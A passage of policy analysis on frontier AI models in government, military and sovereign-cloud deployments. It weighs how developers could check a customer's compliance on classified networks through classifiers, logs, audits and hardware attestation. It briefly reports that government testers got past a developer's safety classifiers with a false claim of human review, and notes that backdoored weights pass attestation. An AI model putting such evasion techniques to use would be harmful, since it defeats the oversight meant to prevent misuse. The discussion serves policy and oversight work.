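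On 30 April 2025, shortly before the report, Microsoft tried to reassure European governments by promising to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. These promises make it less likely that a whole country would suddenly lose service. They might not have helped Khan, because the sanctions targeted one person and did not suspend Microsoft's European operations.

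A closer example for frontier models came in June, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Bedrock, citing a US export control directive. A customer that had built a service around either model would have had to replace the model at once, however carefully AWS protected the prompts.

A disconnected system is the best protection against such a sudden cut-off, because nobody can switch it off from abroad, but this protection weakens as the equipment and the model age. A German AWS subsidiary could run the region without a connection to the United States, but its managers might have to choose between an instruction from their American parent company and their duties under German law.

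Cornelißen distinguishes between keeping the provider from seeing the data and being able to continue if the provider refuses or is forbidden to supply the service. He thinks Claude in an AI Factory does much better on the first than on the second, and recommends open models to customers who need both. That seems right, though those customers may have to accept a less capable model.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

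A government can avoid much of this problem if the developer is in its own country. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI company. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement.

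No American order could directly force Mistral to withdraw its models from the French army, and French courts would probably hear any dispute between Mistral and the army. Mistral uses this independence as a selling point. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* argues that every country "must be in control of the models it uses" and of the computing capacity behind them. France does not fully control that capacity, because Mistral depends heavily on chips from Nvidia, an American company. An export ban would not stop the chips France already has, but it could prevent the army from getting more.

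Mistral is under the same jurisdiction as the French military, but that does not help it see what soldiers ask its models. On an isolated network, it would depend on the ministry to tell it, as Anthropic depends on the government in the United States. The shared jurisdiction also gives the French state more power over the company. French law allows the government to requisition goods and services for national defence, so Mistral could face the kind of pressure that Hegseth put on Anthropic when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. It is unclear whether Mistral's agreement contains any limits on military use.

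### What the EU AI Act excludes

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If the French army uses a model to choose targets, the act therefore doesn't limit that use, but French law and the international law of war still apply.

The exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for exempt purposes, so a system that also serves an ordinary purpose has to comply. Police work is not exempt. Suppose an interior ministry runs one tool on a sovereign cloud to summarise case files for its intelligence service and its asylum office. The act covers that tool because asylum work is not national security. The ministry could keep its intelligence work outside the act by giving the intelligence service a separate system.

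Ordinary public bodies must obey the EU AI Act's bans, including those on social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition in public places. The act also treats certain uses as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits or assessing asylum claims. An authority that uses AI for these must arrange human oversight, keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and assess the effect on people's rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027.

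Under the high-risk rules, an authority must also report serious incidents to the system's provider and to a regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, major damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If a welfare office's model illegally discriminated against disabled applicants, the office might have to report it even if nobody was physically hurt. California's law on frontier models would not require that report. The provider that receives the report may be the integrator that built the welfare system, and the integrator would not always pass it on to OpenAI or Anthropic. Police forces may also withhold sensitive operational data from their reports.

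The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act's military exemption refers to AI "systems" rather than models, so a developer that sells a model to the European public probably can't avoid these duties by also selling it to an army.

### Who loses sight of the model, and who can still stop it?

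To enforce a restriction, a supplier must be able to see how its model is used and to stop that use. A customer that fears being watched and cut off wants to take away both abilities.

Suppose several ministries in an authoritarian country share an AI Factory, and one uses Claude to compile files on journalists. Claude might refuse some requests. Anthropic would not see the prompts, and AWS says its operators could not read them either. AWS operates the equipment, so if a journalist published proof, it could probably suspend the service, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit. If the ministry instead ran an open-weight model on a disconnected Microsoft system, it could continue after the story appeared.

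Anthropic cannot see the prompts to Claude Gov in the American classified regions either, but there it can cite the US government's vetting of users as a reason to waive its biological classifiers. It would need a different reason in a country whose vetting it cannot assess. Much of the evidence about the Pentagon's use of AI has come from lawsuits, congressional letters and document requests, and an American developer may learn less from these about a foreign deployment.

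Developers have been firmer about protecting their weights than about seeing how customers use their models. Amazon says AI Factories meet security requirements set by Anthropic. Google's air-gapped terms require customers to lock the rooms that hold its models, log who has access to them, and escort visitors. If somebody gains unauthorised access to a model, the customer must tell Google without undue delay. Those terms do not require customers to report that officials used Gemini for a forbidden purpose, though the main agreement might.

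## Could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A developer that limits how an agency may use its model needs evidence that the agency is complying. The best evidence is the prompts, but on a classified network these can reveal whom the agency is watching, what it plans to attack and how it gets its information. The agency cannot show them to a company whose staff mostly lack clearances, and the company cannot check a mere promise of compliance.

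The government has a similar problem checking what the developer supplies. Justice Department lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the defence department cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Official rules offer limited help so far. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the government's classification system, acknowledged in March that agencies often adopt AI faster than officials can write guidance for it.

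### Cleared staff from the developer

The simplest method is for some of the developer's employees to get security clearances and read a sample of the prompts. These employees can do things that software cannot, such as watching how an officer checks a list of targets.

The developer's cleared employees would miss any programme the agency kept them out of, because a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle someone to see everything at that level. The developer would have to trust the agency to give them a fair sample, and trust its employees' judgement without hearing their reasons. The developer and the agency could agree in advance on a short unclassified statement, such as "I saw no breach this quarter", that an employee could send to the developer without describing any operation. If the employee stopped sending it, the developer would know to ask questions.

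OpenAI says it has cleared staff involved in its classified deployment, but has not published what they can see or report. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* accepts that these staff arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had, but doubts that OpenAI would refuse a Pentagon request to remove a safeguard.

### Reporting only the number of alerts

A classifier inside the network could examine every prompt and send the developer only a monthly total for each category of forbidden work, such as domestic surveillance. The developer would learn roughly how often prompts resembled forbidden work, but not who sent them or why. The developer would have to trust the agency to leave the classifier on and report the true totals.

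Publishing numbers about secret work has a precedent. US law lets technology companies disclose how many national security demands for data they receive, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 499.

Contract terms might prevent even this. One draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause treated logs and metadata as government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, but exempted technical data with no "government usage context", such as token counts, which measure how much text a model processes. A count of surveillance alerts probably reveals how the government uses the model, so it might not be exempt. The revised draft allowed more room for checks. It called for safeguards that allow monitoring without exposing data and for audit logs that do not display it, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

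False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose an agency's staff send one million prompts a month, and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 95 violations and about 10,000 permitted prompts.

| | Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Permitted work | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
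| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is a real violation. Someone with the right clearance has to read all 10,094 alerts to find the 95 violations. At three minutes each, that would take about 500 hours, or a month's work for three people. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of permitted prompts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and one alert in 12 would be a real violation.

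A developer that received only the total would learn almost nothing. If nobody had broken the rules, the classifier would still have flagged about 10,000 prompts. The 100 violations raise the expected total by 94, but chance alone can easily change the number of false alarms by 100 from one month to the next.

Totals are more useful for detecting a large programme. If an office sent 5,000 forbidden prompts, the total would rise to about 14,700, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. But a new war or a new kind of work might also cause a jump, so the developer would still need someone to investigate.

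### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier to flag conversations that might involve nuclear weapons development. It did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA knew which technical questions might point to a weapons programme, but much of that knowledge was classified, and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private.

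NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would give away dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a safeguard that the company and NNSA started work on after a year of tests. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, who used it to build a real-time classifier.

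Anthropic and NNSA then had to test the classifier without using real conversations or nuclear secrets. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

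In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the classifier rarely raises them, because the test probably included few harmless prompts. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about three quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. If there were just over 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts could quite easily make no mistakes on 80 of them, but it would raise a great many false alarms on a public chatbot, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

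Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A further step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for real traffic.

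NNSA was able to check the classifier's judgement without seeing any user's conversation. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That is a fair challenge to how much danger the classifier prevents, but it does not undermine the method used to check it.

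The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. After President Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders affected the classifier or whether the joint work later resumed.

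### Why surveillance and weapons are harder

An agency and a developer could apply part of this method to surveillance restrictions. They could write prompts about invented people, agree on which prompts would break the contract, and test a classifier on them without exposing a real target. OpenAI wrote in March that the Department of War planned a working group with AI developers and cloud providers, which might be a suitable place to do this.

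But an agency and an AI company might never agree on how to label surveillance prompts. NNSA and Anthropic both wanted to stop members of the public from building nuclear weapons. With surveillance, the agency would be labelling its own prompts, and it might see nothing wrong with the disputed work. Transformer notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not believe it needs a warrant.

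The text of a prompt also reveals less about surveillance than about weapons work. A request for help designing a nuclear weapon is alarming whoever sends it, but a request to trace a phone's movements may be allowed or forbidden depending on where the data came from. During the February negotiations, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer. But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. Amodei has pointed out that a model cannot determine where its data came from, and the same is true of a classifier.

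Office software has the same problem. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models with company tools that returned ordinary business data but not the facts needed to apply the company's rules. It also tested a simple filter that inspected only the visible content of outgoing messages, and notes that commercial filters can also draw on an organisation's own records. An agency could similarly tag each dataset with its source and whether it covers Americans, and the classifier could read the tag. The developer would then have to trust the agency's tags.

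For autonomous weapons, the missing fact is often whether a person reviewed the target. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers, who were studying other kinds of misuse, got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that human review had occurred. Anthropic fixed this, but a classifier would need a record from another system, such as the officer's signed and timestamped approval, to confirm a review. Even that record would not show whether the officer had studied the image or clicked through 50 of them in a minute.

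### Logs for an inspector general

The agency could keep every prompt and answer on its own network and let its inspector general read them. The inspector general could then tell the developer, or Congress, only whether the agency had kept to the terms. This would be much better evidence than a count of alerts, because the inspector general could question the people involved and trace what they did with the answers.

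A classifier with many false alarms is still useful if somebody with access follows up on its alerts. In the example of one million prompts, an inspector who read 3,000 chosen at random would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of the 100 violations. Reading 3,000 of the classifier's alerts instead would turn up about 28.

Someone could hide a violation by deleting it from the log. To make this detectable, the system could calculate a fingerprint for each entry, a short string of characters based on the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing or deleting any entry would then change the day's last fingerprint. The agency could send that last fingerprint to the developer each day. The developer could not work out any prompts from it, but if the agency later rewrote that day's log, the inspector would see that the fingerprints no longer matched. This method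 would not detect prompts that the system never logged.

The developer would have to trust the inspector general, who answers to the government and normally checks compliance with law and official policy rather than a supplier's terms. Congress has made some of those policies apply to commercial models. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603* describes a provision of the 2026 defence law on how the intelligence agencies' AI policies apply to publicly available models in classified environments.

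It is unclear whether any inspector general has used a model's logs in this way. The closest precedent is probably the Justice Department's reviews of FBI searches through communications collected for foreign intelligence. The reviewers examined records of the searches and found many that improperly targeted Americans, though only after the searches had taken place. Government reviewers can therefore uncover violations in secret records.

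### Audits by a cleared third party

An outside auditor with clearances could examine the logs, filters and settings, then give the developer a short unclassified verdict. Unlike an inspector general, the auditor could measure compliance against the contract.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party audits of the leading developers' safety and security practices, with independence as a core principle and careful management of conflicts of interest. The proposal concerns AI companies, and independence would be harder to achieve when auditing an agency. The government would decide which auditors get clearances and which rooms they may enter. If the agency also paid the auditor, the auditor could lose its next contract for writing a critical report. If the developer paid, officials might suspect the auditor of spying for it.

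Agencies are used to relying on private firms to assess cloud providers for FedRAMP, but not to check how officials use a model. It is unclear whether a cleared auditor has ever checked an agency's use of a model against a developer's terms. An audit would also cover only a limited period, and the agency could change a setting afterward.

### Hardware that shows what is running

Some chips can produce evidence of which software a machine has loaded, through remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the method. The software runs in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and data loaded there, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then compare the fingerprint with the expected one.

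A developer could use this to confirm that a classified machine had loaded the model and filters it supplied, without receiving any prompts. If someone had retrained the model or removed a filter, the fingerprint would differ. The department could also confirm that the model in use was the one it had tested. Neither side would learn whether the model contained a backdoor, because a file with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint.

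The developer also wouldn't know whether a second machine was running the model without filters. The developer could encrypt the weights and give the key only to machines that passed the check. But if those machines needed a new key every month, the developer could disable the model by withholding it, which is the power the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the same hardware could also let parties share secret information only for an agreed purpose. A program that both sides had approved would process the information and release a signed result. An agency could let such a program read a month of prompts and report only whether the number of alerts had passed a limit. The signature would prove which program produced the report, but the report would be no more accurate than the classifier that raised the alerts.

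The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of hardware for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar way for auditors to test a model without exposing its weights or their own data. Both are for testing a model, which is easier to arrange than continuously checking how a customer uses it.

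The technology still has gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks of what a customer is running are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the techniques are getting close. It also cites a finding that protected computing on graphics chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which large models usually need, though Nvidia had suggested adding this support. An attacker can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and the government being checked has the skill and physical access to try this. The developer would be relying on the chip's maker and on hardware held by that government.

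### The government's objections

Officials worry about delay. One told Axios in February that there was considerable grey area around Anthropic's two limits, and that the Pentagon could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude unexpectedly blocked some of them. This is a good argument against requiring a supplier's approval during an operation, but it has little force against letting an inspector read last month's logs. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, takes the opposite view on speed, warning in *Emerging Technology* that "policymakers shouldn't adopt faster than we can test and govern".

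Every additional reader could also leak. The department could point out that Amodei's internal memo criticising its deal with OpenAI reached the press within a week, although that memo was not classified. Even alert totals could reveal secrets, because a sudden rise in alerts about targeting might suggest an attack was coming. Reporting the totals months late and in broad bands would reduce that risk, but the developer would also learn of a violation months late.

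The most fundamental objection is to giving a supplier any role in operations. In a March memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an operational veto". Government Executive (2026) reported that he told CNBC in May that the Pentagon did want guardrails "in some ways", but that they had to be consistent with "our values, our mandate, our restrictions". He might therefore accept an inspector who checks compliance with the government's own rules but reject one who checks compliance with a company's stricter rules.

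A method that only reports violations gives the supplier no direct control over the system, so it should also be easier to reconcile with Trump's June order barring suppliers from being able to disable AI that troops depend on. A classifier that blocks requests is more contentious. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks which part of OpenAI's contract would prevail if its safety software blocked a lawful use. That depends on wording that neither side has published.
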